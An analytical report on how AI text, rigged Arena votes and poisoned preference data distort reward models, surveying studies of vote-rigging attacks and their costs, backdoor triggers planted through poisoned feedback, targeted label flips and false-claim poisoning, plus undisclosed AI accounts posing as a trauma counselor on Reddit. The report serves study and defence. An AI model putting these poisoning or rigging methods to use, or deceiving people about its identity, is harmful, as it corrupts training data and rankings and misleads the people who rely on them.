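The best baseline for text in general comes from the Pew Research Center. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an openly available version of Pangram's detector on 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In a random sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs that AI had written or heavily edited them. Many pages in the archive are older than ChatGPT, and among pages published since its release, the share was 35%, according to Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports*.

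The samples go back to January 2021, so the pages from before ChatGPT can be used to check for false positives. Almost none of them could have been AI-written, but the open version of the detector flagged about 1% of those on .com sites. A newer commercial version flagged far fewer of the early pages. In its methods notes, Pew Research Center attributes most of the 1% to human text that the open version misclassified.

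An error of that size could remove a third of a 3% estimate, but it hardly affects a 10% one. If a detector has a 1% false positive rate and catches 90% of machine-written pages, the formula corrects 10% to 10.1%, because the missed pages almost offset the false positives. The upward trend is therefore much better established than any figure for product reviews.

The AI-generated share of pages on .com domains reached 9.4% in the first half of 2026, compared with about 1% for .edu and .gov. Commercial sites have more reason to produce text in bulk, and for the same reason, commercial subjects on a forum will probably attract more AI text than technical ones. But reviews and forum posts are a small part of the web, so these percentages may not apply to them.

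### Forums

The forums used to train reward models differ widely in how much AI text they contain. Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, ran a detector on posts from before and after ChatGPT's release. Between January 2022 and October 2024, the share of posts flagged as AI-written rose from 1.3% to 2.5% on Reddit and from 2.1% to 39% on Quora. If all the posts flagged in January 2022 were false positives and the detector catches 90% of AI-written posts, the corrected shares for October 2024 are about 1.3% and 42%. Volunteer moderators on many Reddit forums remove AI-written posts, which may explain part of the gap. These figures are two years old, and the web has changed considerably since then.

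Stack Exchange, the source of WorldPM's 15 million pairs, is harder to assess. Stack Overflow, its largest site, banned AI-written answers within a week of ChatGPT's release. In 2023 the company that runs it limited when moderators could remove answers for suspected AI use, because it thought they were punishing too many innocent users, and many moderators went on strike. Under either policy, the number of deleted answers would be a better measure of the moderators' standards than of the amount of AI text.

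The share of AI-written posts does not measure the share of false votes, because honest readers and scripts can both vote on any answer, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

An experiment on Reddit shows how AI text can affect votes without any vote-rigging. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a forum where people invite others to change their views. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, and some accounts used invented identities, including that of a trauma counselor. The comments received upvotes and more than 100 "deltas", which users award to comments that change their minds. The forum's rules require people to disclose AI-written comments. Its moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025 and objected strongly that nobody had consented to it.

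Those upvotes are not contamination under the definition used for preference data, because real people cast them sincerely. But some voters presumably rewarded a comment because they thought a counselor was speaking from experience. A reward model trained on such votes would learn to favor claims of personal experience, whether or not they are true. The experiment shows that a small team could run such accounts for months on a closely moderated forum, and that readers would upvote their comments. It doesn't measure how common such accounts are, because the researchers created these themselves.

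Review sites publish figures that have no equivalent for votes. Reddit's safety reports have counted removed posts and punished accounts under "content manipulation", which covers ordinary spam as well as vote-rigging. A count of false votes would be more useful, and a count of those still present when someone downloaded the data would be better still. Glenski and Weninger's experiment showed that automated voting on Reddit was possible, but it did not show that it was common.

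A developer also cannot assume that votes are about as contaminated as reviews. False votes are cheaper than false reviews, but fewer people have a reason to pay for them, and a developer cannot tell without data which difference has the larger effect.

### The estimates compared

The table lists the best available estimate for each signal. The percentages measure different things, so their sum or average would be meaningless.

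| Signal | Best estimate | Date | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that platforms removed as fake | 8.7% of submissions at Tripadvisor, 11% at Trustpilot | 2024 and 2025 | Nobody knows how many fakes remain |
| Reviews that platforms identified as AI-written | 0.7% at Tripadvisor, 2.3% at Yelp | 2024 and 2025 | Includes honest customers who used AI, misses well-disguised text |
| Machine-written reviews on Amazon | 1% to 3% of front-page reviews | July 2025 | Best-sellers only, and sensitive to false positives |
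| Shift in unverified Trustpilot ratings after OpenAI events | 0.34 points more one-star reviews | 2023–2024 | Measures a change only, and the cause is uncertain |
| AI-written web pages in English | 10% of all pages, 35% of those published since ChatGPT | July 2026 | Covers few reviews or forum posts |
| AI-written posts on forums | About 1% on Reddit, about 40% on Quora | October 2024 | Two years old, and posts are not votes |
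| False votes on forums | No estimate | None | Outsiders can't see who voted |
| False reactions inside chat products | No estimate | None | Only the operator can see the accounts |

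## Manipulated votes in public comparisons of AI models

Nobody outside the forums can say how many of their votes are false, but researchers have closely studied how false votes could affect Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena), a website where visitors compare two anonymous AI answers and vote for the better one. Arena is the public rating system closest to AI training, because people judge AI answers directly and each vote already has the form of a preference pair.

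### From a vote to a ranking

A visitor types a prompt, and Arena sends it to two models without showing their names. The visitor picks an answer or declares a tie, and only then sees the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes count toward the ranking only if the visitor cast them before seeing the names.

Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model to score whole AI models rather than single answers. It fits all the scores together, so beating a strong model counts for more than beating a weak one. On the usual scale for such rankings, a model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead should win 51.4% of the time.

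Suppose two leading models are 10 points apart and have been compared 10,000 times. The stronger model should have won about 5,144 times and the weaker 4,856, so 288 extra votes for the weaker model would erase the lead. The actual rating calculation also uses their results against every other model, but the example shows why a few hundred votes can matter on a site that has collected millions.

A developer can train a model on the same votes after removing the ties and the model names. Arena publishes part of its data for researchers. It also tests unreleased models under code names and gives their developers conversation data "to help them improve their models", according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

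Large developers receive the most data from Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, based on how often their models took part in comparisons. A developer that runs its own model for Arena can keep every prompt sent to it. A developer whose model runs on another company's servers could request only 20% of the data involving that model, including the votes.

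### What access to Arena data is worth

Singh and colleagues tested how much this access could help. They trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere, an AI company, varying only the share of Arena data in the training mixture. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, using GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
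|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly. The models had evidently become better at answering the kind of prompts Arena users write without becoming more knowledgeable. Some of these prompts repeat, which makes them easier to prepare for. Of the prompts Cohere received through Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

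LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that a gain on ArenaHard doesn't demonstrate a gain on Arena, because ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. That correlation comes from comparing many different models, and it might not hold for one trained specifically on Arena data. LMArena is therefore right that the size of the gain may not carry over to Arena, but its objection doesn't affect the contrast between the ArenaHard and MMLU results.

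The experiment also provides little evidence about the votes themselves, because it used supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers, not to prefer one answer to another. Singh and several of her co-authors work for Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena and says it received less exposure than its larger competitors.

### How many false votes it takes

Two research teams simulated vote manipulation in studies published in 2025. Both used stored records of about 1.7 million real votes, so they did not affect the live ranking. They had told Arena about the weakness in August and September 2024.

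Arena hides the models' names partly to stop people from voting for a favorite. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that they could still identify a particular model's answers with over 95% accuracy. Their simulated attacker voted for or against a target model whenever it seemed to be one of the two being compared, and otherwise did not vote. The table gives some results for the leading models of 2024.

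| Model | Change in rank | False votes | Comparisons requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4th to 5th | 163 | 10,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| GPT-4o | 3rd to 5th | 3,756 | 237,000 |

The numbers in the last column are much larger because Arena chooses which models appear in each comparison. With about 130 models in the ranking and two in each comparison, a given model appears roughly once in 65 comparisons. An attacker must therefore request about 65 comparisons for every useful vote, and Arena can see all of these requests.

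Huang and colleagues write that moving a model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, which is true for six of the eight possible one-place moves among the top five. Pushing GPT-4o down one place took 3,125 votes. It already had 77,509, more than any other model in the group. Models near the bottom of the ranking had fewer votes and were easier to move. The last-placed model rose four places with 381 votes.

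*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient attack, in which the attacker also votes in comparisons that do not include the target and so does not have to wait for it to appear. This works because Arena calculates all the models' scores together. A vote against a rival one place ahead of the target lowers the rival's score, whichever model it was facing, and slightly changes the scores of other models the rival has faced. Min and colleagues found that hundreds of new votes could improve a model's rank.

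The two studies count votes differently. Min and colleagues count every comparison as a vote, so their hundreds of votes correspond to the last column of the table, not the column of false votes, and the improvement is larger than it first appears. In one demonstration, they simulated about 27,000 new votes for Phi-3-small, a Microsoft model, which rose one place with ordinary voting and 15 with their method.

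Arena said in Huang and colleagues' paper that it was not aware of any attempt to manipulate its ranking. Arena could have missed an attempt, but neither study provides evidence of one. Both simulations also assumed that the false votes would count.

First place can depend on very few votes even if nobody cheats. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing about 0.003% of the votes, or three in every 100,000, can change which model is first. Those votes have to be chosen for their effect, and an attacker can't delete other people's votes, so the finding shows that a narrow lead is fragile but doesn't measure how easily someone could manipulate it.

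Singh and colleagues found that rankings on the live site were similarly fragile. They entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores did not show a real difference, but a reader who looked only at the order would have seen one copy well ahead of the other. Arena has since begun to publish a "rank spread" beside each rank, which gives the best and worst positions consistent with the margins of error. A manipulator can still reverse the order of two models with overlapping spreads, but the change should mislead fewer people.

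### Who gains from a higher rank

A high rank brings AI developers attention and customers. People with no connection to a developer can also profit by betting on the ranking. Polymarket, a site for betting on future events, has a market on which company will have the best AI model at the end of 2026. According to Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, Arena's text ranking at noon Eastern Time on December 31 will determine the outcome. Struct's *Will Meta have a #1 AI model this year* lists $1.81 million in trading on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of June 2026.

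Castle sells protection against bots, so it benefits when people take this threat seriously, but bettors do have an incentive to manipulate votes. A bettor needs the false votes to last only until the market settles. Castle describes a case from June 2026 in which a song briefly reached first place on Spotify's US chart. Kalshi, another betting site, paid out on that result. Spotify then removed more than 500,000 artificial streams, and the song dropped to fourth. Nobody has publicly proved that a bettor was responsible.

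A bettor would also have no reason to care what happens to the votes after the payout. Any votes Arena failed to remove could later enter a training set, as could votes bought to promote a product on a forum.

### What the defenses add to the cost

Huang and colleagues express the cost of an attack as:

cost = (N / m, rounded up) × cost of an account + N × cost per action + preparation

N is the number of actions the attacker needs, and m is the number each account can perform before the site stops it. Without any defenses, one account can perform every action at almost no cost, so the only significant expense is preparation, estimated at $440. Arena already had some defenses at the time, so $440 was not the cost of attacking the live site.

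A required login raises the cost of an account, and a rate limit lowers m. They work best together, because a limit per account does little if accounts are free. Suppose an attacker needs 45,000 comparisons, the site allows 50 per account, and an account with a confirmed phone number costs $2. The attacker then needs 900 accounts, for a total of $1,800. Halving the limit would double that cost. Honest visitors already have a phone number or email address, so logging in takes them little effort, but some may ask different questions or leave if they are no longer anonymous.

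CAPTCHAs and other bot checks raise the cost per action. Huang and colleagues expected a larger effect from a rule that rejects or gives less weight to previously used prompts, because an attacker would then have to spend about $2.20 to prepare each new prompt. Moving a model from second to first place would cost an extra $99,000 if the rule covered all 45,000 comparisons. If it covered only prompts that lead to a vote, an attacker could reuse a prompt until the target model appeared, and the added cost would be only about $1,500.

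The site can also look for people with unusual voting patterns. Huang and colleagues propose a test that calculates how likely an ordinary visitor would be to cast a given series of votes, then flags anyone whose pattern falls among the least likely 1%. By design, this flags about one honest visitor in a hundred. The test caught a simulated attacker who always favored the target and voted at random on other pairs, but it missed the attacker who followed the public ranking on those other pairs, because the votes then looked normal.

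A proposed countermeasure is to add small random errors to the published scores. An attacker who copies the published ranking would also copy the errors, which Arena could recognize. Larger errors make the attacker easier to catch but make the public ranking less accurate.

No combination of these measures stops an attacker who can pay enough real people to vote. Huang and colleagues concede this and aim only to make manipulation more expensive.

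### What Arena has reported

By early 2025, Arena used bot protection from the internet company Cloudflare, rate limits and detection of malicious users. It was adding a login and reCAPTCHA, Google's bot check. Its current policy covers how it selects models and requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists one, but does not describe these defenses. In its FAQ, Arena invites visitors to submit as many votes as they like. It may still limit automated voting, but an outsider can't calculate the current cost of an attack without knowing m.

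The entries in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* from April 21 to October 26, 2026 include no reports of manipulated votes. This is weak evidence that there were none, since the log covers new models and changes to Arena's methods, not security incidents. Reddit, by contrast, said in July 2026 that its systems were canceling nearly two million fake votes a day, according to Castle, a figure that includes only the votes Reddit caught.

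The log describes biases among visitors who may have been honest. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its chats with a single model into comparisons between two, and on May 12 it started counting the votes. Arena found that these visitors favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to.

Arena corrected for both biases by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry calculation. If the left-hand answer has an advantage b, for example, its chance of winning becomes sigmoid(r_left − r_right + b). With b = 0.1, the left-hand answer would win 52.5% of the votes between two equally good models, and the calculation would still score the models as equals. The correction changes only the scores, so a developer who trains on the raw votes would have to make a similar correction.

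Arena has also begun to use signals other than votes. Its Agent Arena ranking, which started on June 4, covers AI systems that carry out longer tasks and draws on user behavior such as file downloads, retries and signs of disapproval. Faking these signals would probably take more work than clicking on an answer, because the manipulator would have to act out a plausible session.

### Changing a rank and changing a model

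The number of false votes needed to change a rank may be too small to noticeably change a model trained on the votes. In the example of two models 10 points apart, 288 extra votes erased the lead, but they moved the weaker model's share of the votes only from 48.6% to 50%. The ranking changes as soon as one score passes the other, however small the difference. A reward model trained on all 10,288 comparisons would learn almost the same preferences as one trained on the original 10,000.

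A reward model also normally sees only the text of the answers, without the models' names. The 696 votes that put Gemini 1.5 Pro in first place would be about 0.04% of a training set of 1.7 million pairs. Many of them would be correct labels, because a second-ranked model wins many of its comparisons in honest voting. The rest could teach the reward model only to favor whatever distinguishes Gemini's answers from those of other models, such as their tone or formatting. Min and colleagues' method would add more false labels because it involves voting in almost every comparison. The 27,000 votes in their demonstration would be about 1.6% of the pairs.

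False votes can influence a developer's choices even if the developer never trains a model on them. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 unreleased versions on Arena before it launched Llama 4. A developer with several similar candidates may release the one that scored best, though each may have only a thousand or so votes. A few hundred false votes could then help decide which one it releases.

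Someone who wanted to change what a model learns rather than how it ranks could write prompts about one subject and always vote for the answer that took their side, whichever model wrote it. Their votes might then be spread evenly across the models, and a test for voters who favor a particular model would not flag them.

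## What false ratings do to a reward model

Someone who always votes for the same side of an issue may barely change a ranking of AI models. A reward model trained on those votes is more vulnerable because it learns any patterns in the voters' choices. Careless voters can get just as many labels wrong but do much less harm, since their mistakes don't favor any particular answer. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) also distinguishes deliberate flips from random noise caused by annotators' errors and limited expertise.

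### Random errors and coordinated errors

Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B, but one vote in ten, picked at random, ends up reversed. Write P for the true share and e for the flip rate, the share of labels that are the reverse of the real preference. The recorded votes for A come from A's supporters whose votes survive, P(1 − e), and from B's supporters whose votes flip, (1 − P)e. Added together, they give:

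observed share = (1 − 2e)P + e

If A truly wins 80% of votes (P = 0.80) and 10% of votes are flipped at random (e = 0.10), A's observed share is 0.74. The gap between the two scores shrinks from ln(0.80/0.20), or 1.39, to ln(0.74/0.26), or 1.05, but A still scores higher. Random flips pull every result towards 50%, but they can't push it past 50% unless they reverse more than half of the votes.

Coordinated votes can. Take pairs in which one answer recommends a certain brand of kettle and the other doesn't, and suppose honest voters prefer the answer with the brand 45% of the time. The manufacturer hires a group that always picks the brand. If e now stands for the group's share of all votes on these pairs, the result is:

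observed share = (1 − e)P + e

With P = 0.45 and e = 0.10, the observed share is 0.505. Because this is more than half, the reward model learns to score an answer that recommends the brand slightly higher than one that doesn't.

Only 5.5% of the labels in this example are wrong, because 45% of the time the group picks the answer an honest voter would have picked. If 5.5% of the labels had flipped at random, the brand's share would have moved from 45% to 45.6%, and the brand would still have lost.

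If a group casts false votes for an option that a minority share P of honest raters prefer, it needs more than (0.5 − P)/(1 − P) of all votes to reverse the result. That is about 2% when honest opinion is split 49 to 51, 9% at 45 to 55, and 29% at 30 to 70. Manipulation therefore takes the smallest share of false votes where honest opinion is closely divided, as it often is in matters of taste.

These are shares of the votes on pairs that differ in the favored feature, not of the whole dataset. If 1,000 pairs in a dataset of a million bear on this brand of kettle, 100 votes are 10% of the relevant votes and 0.01% of the total.

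The second formula applies whatever the raters intend. The Meta users who left a heart when they said goodbye all pushed the reward model in one direction, and an AI rater with a consistent bias would do the same.

Both calculations assume that there are enough votes for the shares to stabilize, that honest mistakes don't depend on an answer's content, and that the reward model can detect the favored feature and fits the observed shares exactly. The first assumption is the least realistic, since most real pairs have a single label.

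### How training enlarges a small shift

The hired group moved the score gap between the two answers from ln(0.45/0.55), or −0.20, to ln(0.505/0.495), or 0.02. This shift of about 0.22 is small, but policy training can amplify its effect. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(r/τ), where e is now the mathematical constant and τ sets the penalty for drifting from the reference model. A shift of d in the score gap therefore multiplies the odds of the favored answer by e^(d/τ). With τ = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of e^2.2, or about nine.

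If the starting model gives the two answers equally often, a policy trained on the honest votes would recommend the brand about 12% of the time. With the false votes included, it would do so about 55% of the time. A 5.5-point change in the votes would therefore raise the policy's recommendation rate by 43 points. With τ = 1, the policy would match the votes and move from 45% to 50.5%.

The same process makes random errors matter less. In the earlier example, where 80% of people preferred A, a policy with τ = 0.1 would give A more than 99.99% of the time with or without the random flips. At a low τ, the policy's output depends mostly on which answer has more votes, and random flips rarely change that when there are many votes.

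The ninefold figure is for the exact solution to the training objective, so a developer who stops training early will see a smaller change. The figure also holds only if the false votes affect the scores of the policy's own answers in the same way, no other reward offsets that effect, and the starting model already recommends the brand sometimes. If the starting model never mentions the brand, the probability of a recommendation is zero, and multiplying it leaves it at zero.

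### Random flips in real datasets

Random errors do more damage than the formula suggests. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) trained 3-billion-parameter reward models on three public preference datasets and randomly flipped some of the labels. The models' average accuracy fell from 72.4% with the original labels to 67.8% with 20% flipped and 63.4% with 40% flipped. The models trained on one dataset, Skywork-Reward, dropped from 83.9% to 60.6% on RewardBench.

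With unlimited data, flipping even 40% of the labels would leave the majority label for each pair the same and barely affect accuracy. But when a real pair has only one label and that label is wrong, there is no majority to correct it. The network has to infer the right answer from similar pairs, and it may memorize the wrong label if it is trained on it repeatedly.

Flip rates this high are plausible. Zhang and colleagues cite estimates that 20% to 40% of the labels in open preference datasets are wrong in this sense, and report that annotators at Anthropic and NVIDIA agreed only 60% to 70% of the time. Some of that disagreement surely reflects honest differences in taste. Even so, these datasets probably already contain more noisy labels than a manipulator would add, so an audit that only counts doubtful labels could easily miss an attack.

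Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, compared random and targeted flips. They trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related pairs. For the targeted flips, they chose the pairs that most strongly reinforced safe behavior, which they identified with a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into recognizable features. The table gives the results for the 3-billion-parameter model on RewardBench.

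| Labels flipped | Safety score | Chat score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| 0.5% at random | 94.7 | 90.2 |
| 0.5% targeted | 86.9 | 90.8 |
| 5% at random | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| 5% targeted | 75.1 | 90.5 |

About 510 targeted flips lowered the safety score far more than 5,100 random ones. The targeted flips left the chat score intact, so a developer who tested only general conversation would have seen nothing wrong. Random flips at 5% lowered the chat score by about five points.

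An outsider could not easily repeat this, because Shi and colleagues could examine a reward model trained on the data and change any label they liked, and someone voting on a website can do neither. Their result is better read as a measure of how much labels differ in influence than as a forecast of what 510 false votes would do.

### From the reward model to the policy

A corrupted reward model doesn't always produce a corrupted policy. The clearest evidence comes from an early experiment in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023). It simulated a dishonest annotator trying to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. The trigger was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. The experiment used the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Anthropic's public comparisons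 of harmful and harmless answers.

Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 pairs, was enough to mislead the reward model. On prompts with the trigger, the smaller model's accuracy at picking the harmless answer fell from 73% to 43%, which is worse than guessing. Its accuracy on prompts without the trigger didn't fall, even when 10% of the data was poisoned. The policy was much harder to corrupt. The backdoor worked reliably there only when about 5% of the pairs were poisoned, or about 3% if the attack covered a single topic.

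The amplification formula describes where training on a given prompt ends up, not how quickly it gets there, so this result doesn't contradict it, though it seems to. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, only one training prompt in 200 contains the trigger. The policy also rarely gives harmful answers at first, so it has few chances to receive the mistaken reward. Rando and Tramèr point out that more poisoned pairs help the attack by making the reward model more confident in its error and by putting the trigger into more of the prompts on which the policy trains. A preference for a brand of kettle would not face the same obstacle, because ordinary questions about kettles would elicit it and the policy would often mention brands from the start.

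In 2024, Baumgärtner and colleagues extended this work by inserting complete poisoned pairs into the data, and Fu and colleagues built a benchmark of such attacks that included DPO. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) observe in *LLM Hypnosis* that these attacks typically assumed an attacker who controlled both the prompts and the answers. Such an attacker is more like a dishonest data supplier than a member of the public.

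Changing only the labels can have a large effect on a model's ordinary behavior. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) used an existing method to flip 5% of the labels so that longer answers won more often. They trained three small language models on the altered data with DPO (τ = 0.1). On a dataset of about 74,000 pairs, the models' answers became 25% to 44% longer than those of models trained on the original labels. On a dataset of about 161,000 pairs, they became 55% to 163% longer, although the largest figure has a standard error of 55 percentage points.

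Length was an easy target because honest preference data often favors longer answers already, and any model can write more. Kusaka and colleagues also found that many of the flips were redundant. They could restore between 8% and 30% of the flipped labels and still get longer answers, though in some cases the effect became weaker. The share they could restore was highest on the larger dataset, where many pairs have much the same effect on the reward model. On a third dataset of only 3,820 pairs, they found no flips they could restore.

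### False claims learned from ordinary ratings

*LLM Hypnosis* tests the attack closest to what a member of the public could do. Its simulated attacker can write prompts and rate the replies but can't edit the replies or the training data. The attacker uses prompts that lead the model to make a false claim some of the time, and gives a positive rating when it does. Hillel and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Zephyr, mostly with a method that learns from positive and negative ratings of individual replies, much as a developer might use thumbs-up data.

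One test used an invented animal. The training set had 2,000 examples, 10% from the attacker and the rest from a standard collection of preferences. The model chose the false description of the animal in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had also included the test question. In a second test, which used false but plausible financial news, the share rose from 34% to 81%. General knowledge scores hardly changed in either test.

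The poisoning had much less effect when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 training examples, as many as 40% of them poisoned, it went back to its original answers about the animal and the news. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave false answers 16% of the time. A developer's feedback is unlikely to be half false, so the multiple-choice figures greatly overstate what a user of the trained model would see.

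The exception was computer code. After training with 10% poisoned data, the model used an insecure setting in 60% of its open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favor something it already does than to teach it a new concept. This is consistent with the amplification formula, because training can multiply the rate of insecure code if the model already writes it sometimes. The result also suggests that false ratings are more dangerous for habits and tastes than for facts.

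The training method also made a large difference. When Hillel and colleagues repeated the invented-animal test with DPO, they reported effects of 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open answers. These are far below the earlier 51% and 65%, although they call the effects comparable. The DPO result shows that the attack isn't limited to one training method, but it gives little reason to expect the same strength with others.

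These results all come from simulated logs, in which the honest ratings were unrelated to the attacker's subject. In a real product, other people might ask about the same financial news and reject the false version.

An attacker who can supply other parts of the record doesn't need false labels. In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) poisoned preference data for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The preferred answers in their pairs were correct, but they altered the images in ways people would hardly notice. With 2% of the pairs poisoned, a 2-billion-parameter model called red traffic lights green in 98% of tests. It still described ordinary green lights correctly about 97% of the time.

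That was the most successful of the three tasks on this model. In the others, the success rate was 80% for mistaking one politician for another, and 67% for getting the color of a car wrong even with 5% of the pairs poisoned. Swapping the labels on unaltered images worked about as well, with success rates of 84%, 64% and 98.5%, but a person checking the labels on altered images would find nothing to correct. Altering the images requires a copy of the model before training, so it only works on models whose developers publish their weights. It also has no equivalent for upvotes or star ratings.

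### Share or number of false examples

Larger datasets offer protection if an attack needs a fixed share of the data, because the attacker must supply more false ratings, but they offer none if it needs a fixed number. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) strongly supports the second possibility.

In their main experiment, Souly and colleagues studied pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and mixed in documents designed to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred of these documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest model trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on example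 answers. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

Neither experiment used preference data. Further training on clean text also weakened one of the backdoors, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether any would survive a commercial model's full training sequence.

The table compares the number and share of poisoned examples in several of the experiments. Some of the numbers are calculated from the reported shares.

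| Experiment | Training data | Poisoned examples | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr, reward model | About 42,500 pairs | 212 | 0.5% | Prefers harmful answers after a trigger |
| Rando and Tramèr, policy | About 42,500 pairs | About 2,100 | 5% | Gives harmful answers after a trigger |
| Shi and colleagues | About 102,000 pairs | About 510 | 0.5% | Safety score falls by 8 to 9 points |
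| Kusaka and colleagues | 160,800 pairs | About 8,000 | 5% | Answers 55% to 163% longer |
| Hillel and colleagues | About 10,100 ratings | 100 | 1% | Picks false news 73% of the time, up from 34% |
| Souly and colleagues, largest model | 260 billion tokens (word pieces) | 250 documents | 0.00016% | Writes gibberish after a trigger |

Hillel and colleagues offer the best evidence that the number of poisoned ratings matters for preference data. In the financial news test, they varied the numbers of poisoned and honest ratings and found that the attack's success depended mainly on how many were poisoned. A hundred poisoned ratings still had a strong effect among 10,000 honest ones, at least in multiple choice.

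Rando and Tramèr concluded the opposite, that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the policy sees. When they poisoned 3% of the data and trained the policy for two rounds, the backdoor worked, but less well than with 5% and one round. This comparison is a weak test because the second round repeated the same prompts and the dataset stayed the same size.

Theory also suggests that the effect of false labels depends on their share of the dataset. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) analyzed a simplified form of DPO and proved that reversing a label changes the training signal by the same amount, whatever the policy has learned so far. An attacker must flip enough labels to cancel the honest data's pull away from the attacker's goal, and each flip can cancel only a limited amount of it. Since that pull is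 a sum over all the honest pairs, doubling the dataset with similar pairs would roughly double the number of flips required. Yang and colleagues also cite a proof by Nika and colleagues that the number of new poisoned pairs an attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. A secret trigger occurs nowhere in the honest data, so no honest vote counts against it. In the earlier formula, the attacker casts nearly 100% of the relevant votes however large the dataset becomes. The invented animal and the false news were similar, because the honest ratings were about other things. Hillel and colleagues likewise suggest that clean feedback is too unrelated to the false claim to cancel it. An attacker who wants the model to prefer longer answers, by contrast, competes with every honest vote between two answers of different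 lengths.

The attacker's share of the votes on a particular question is therefore a better guide to the damage than the number of false votes or their share of the whole dataset. A large dataset protects popular subjects, on which many honest people vote, but does little for obscure ones. Lam and Riedl's invented film fans likewise had more influence over films that few real people had rated. Obscure subjects always have some protection, because a reward model also applies what it learned elsewhere. Thousands of honest votes against answers that read like advertisements would count against a similar recommendation for an obscure kettle, even if nobody had voted on that kettle.

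### From experiments to working products

The language models in the preference experiments had between 1 billion and 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models are thought to have. Within that range, larger models were not reliably harder to mislead. Rando and Tramèr found no difference between the two sizes they tested. Jian and Yang found the smaller of two related models easier to mislead about traffic lights and the larger one easier to mislead about cars. Kusaka and colleagues proved that an attack on a reward model with fixed features never becomes easier when the model can distinguish more features, which is some reason to expect larger models to be harder to attack. But in their tests on the larger dataset, the biggest model's answers lengthened the most. These results are too mixed to support a prediction about models many times larger.

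Most of these experiments also left out filtering. Rando and Tramèr assumed that nobody checked the labels, and Hillel and colleagues could not test the private safeguards of commercial products. Filtering would probably stop some attacks more easily than others. The targeted flips in *SAFER* reversed the pairs that most clearly favored safe behavior, so a decent existing reward model's scores would contradict many of the flipped labels. A filter like the one Wang and colleagues tried on forum votes would have removed those. Filtering would be much less useful against votes on closely divided questions, where a false label looks like an ordinary difference of opinion. Some training methods correct for a known rate of random flips, but they assume errors have no direction, so they are poorly suited to votes that all favor one side.

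Mixing in other rewards considerably reduces the effect of false ratings. If a manipulator shifted the score from a reward model for hearts by 0.22, and that model had a weight of 0.1, as in one of Han and colleagues' tests at Meta, the total reward would shift by only 0.022. With τ = 0.1, the odds of the favored answer would rise by about 25% instead of ninefold. At the higher weight of 0.3, they would nearly double. These figures illustrate the principle but don't estimate the effect at Meta, because they assume the score scale from the kettle example, which Han and colleagues didn't use. The other rewards can also offset a shift only if they favor a different answer. If a helpfulness model scored two brands of kettle equally, it would not offset even a small shift.

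The later Meta team, Nie and colleagues, used thumbs-ups only to help choose the best of several generated replies, which limits how much a round of training can amplify any reply. If a developer generates eight replies and trains the next model to imitate the best one, no reply can become more than eight times as likely in a single round. Several rounds could still add up to a larger change.

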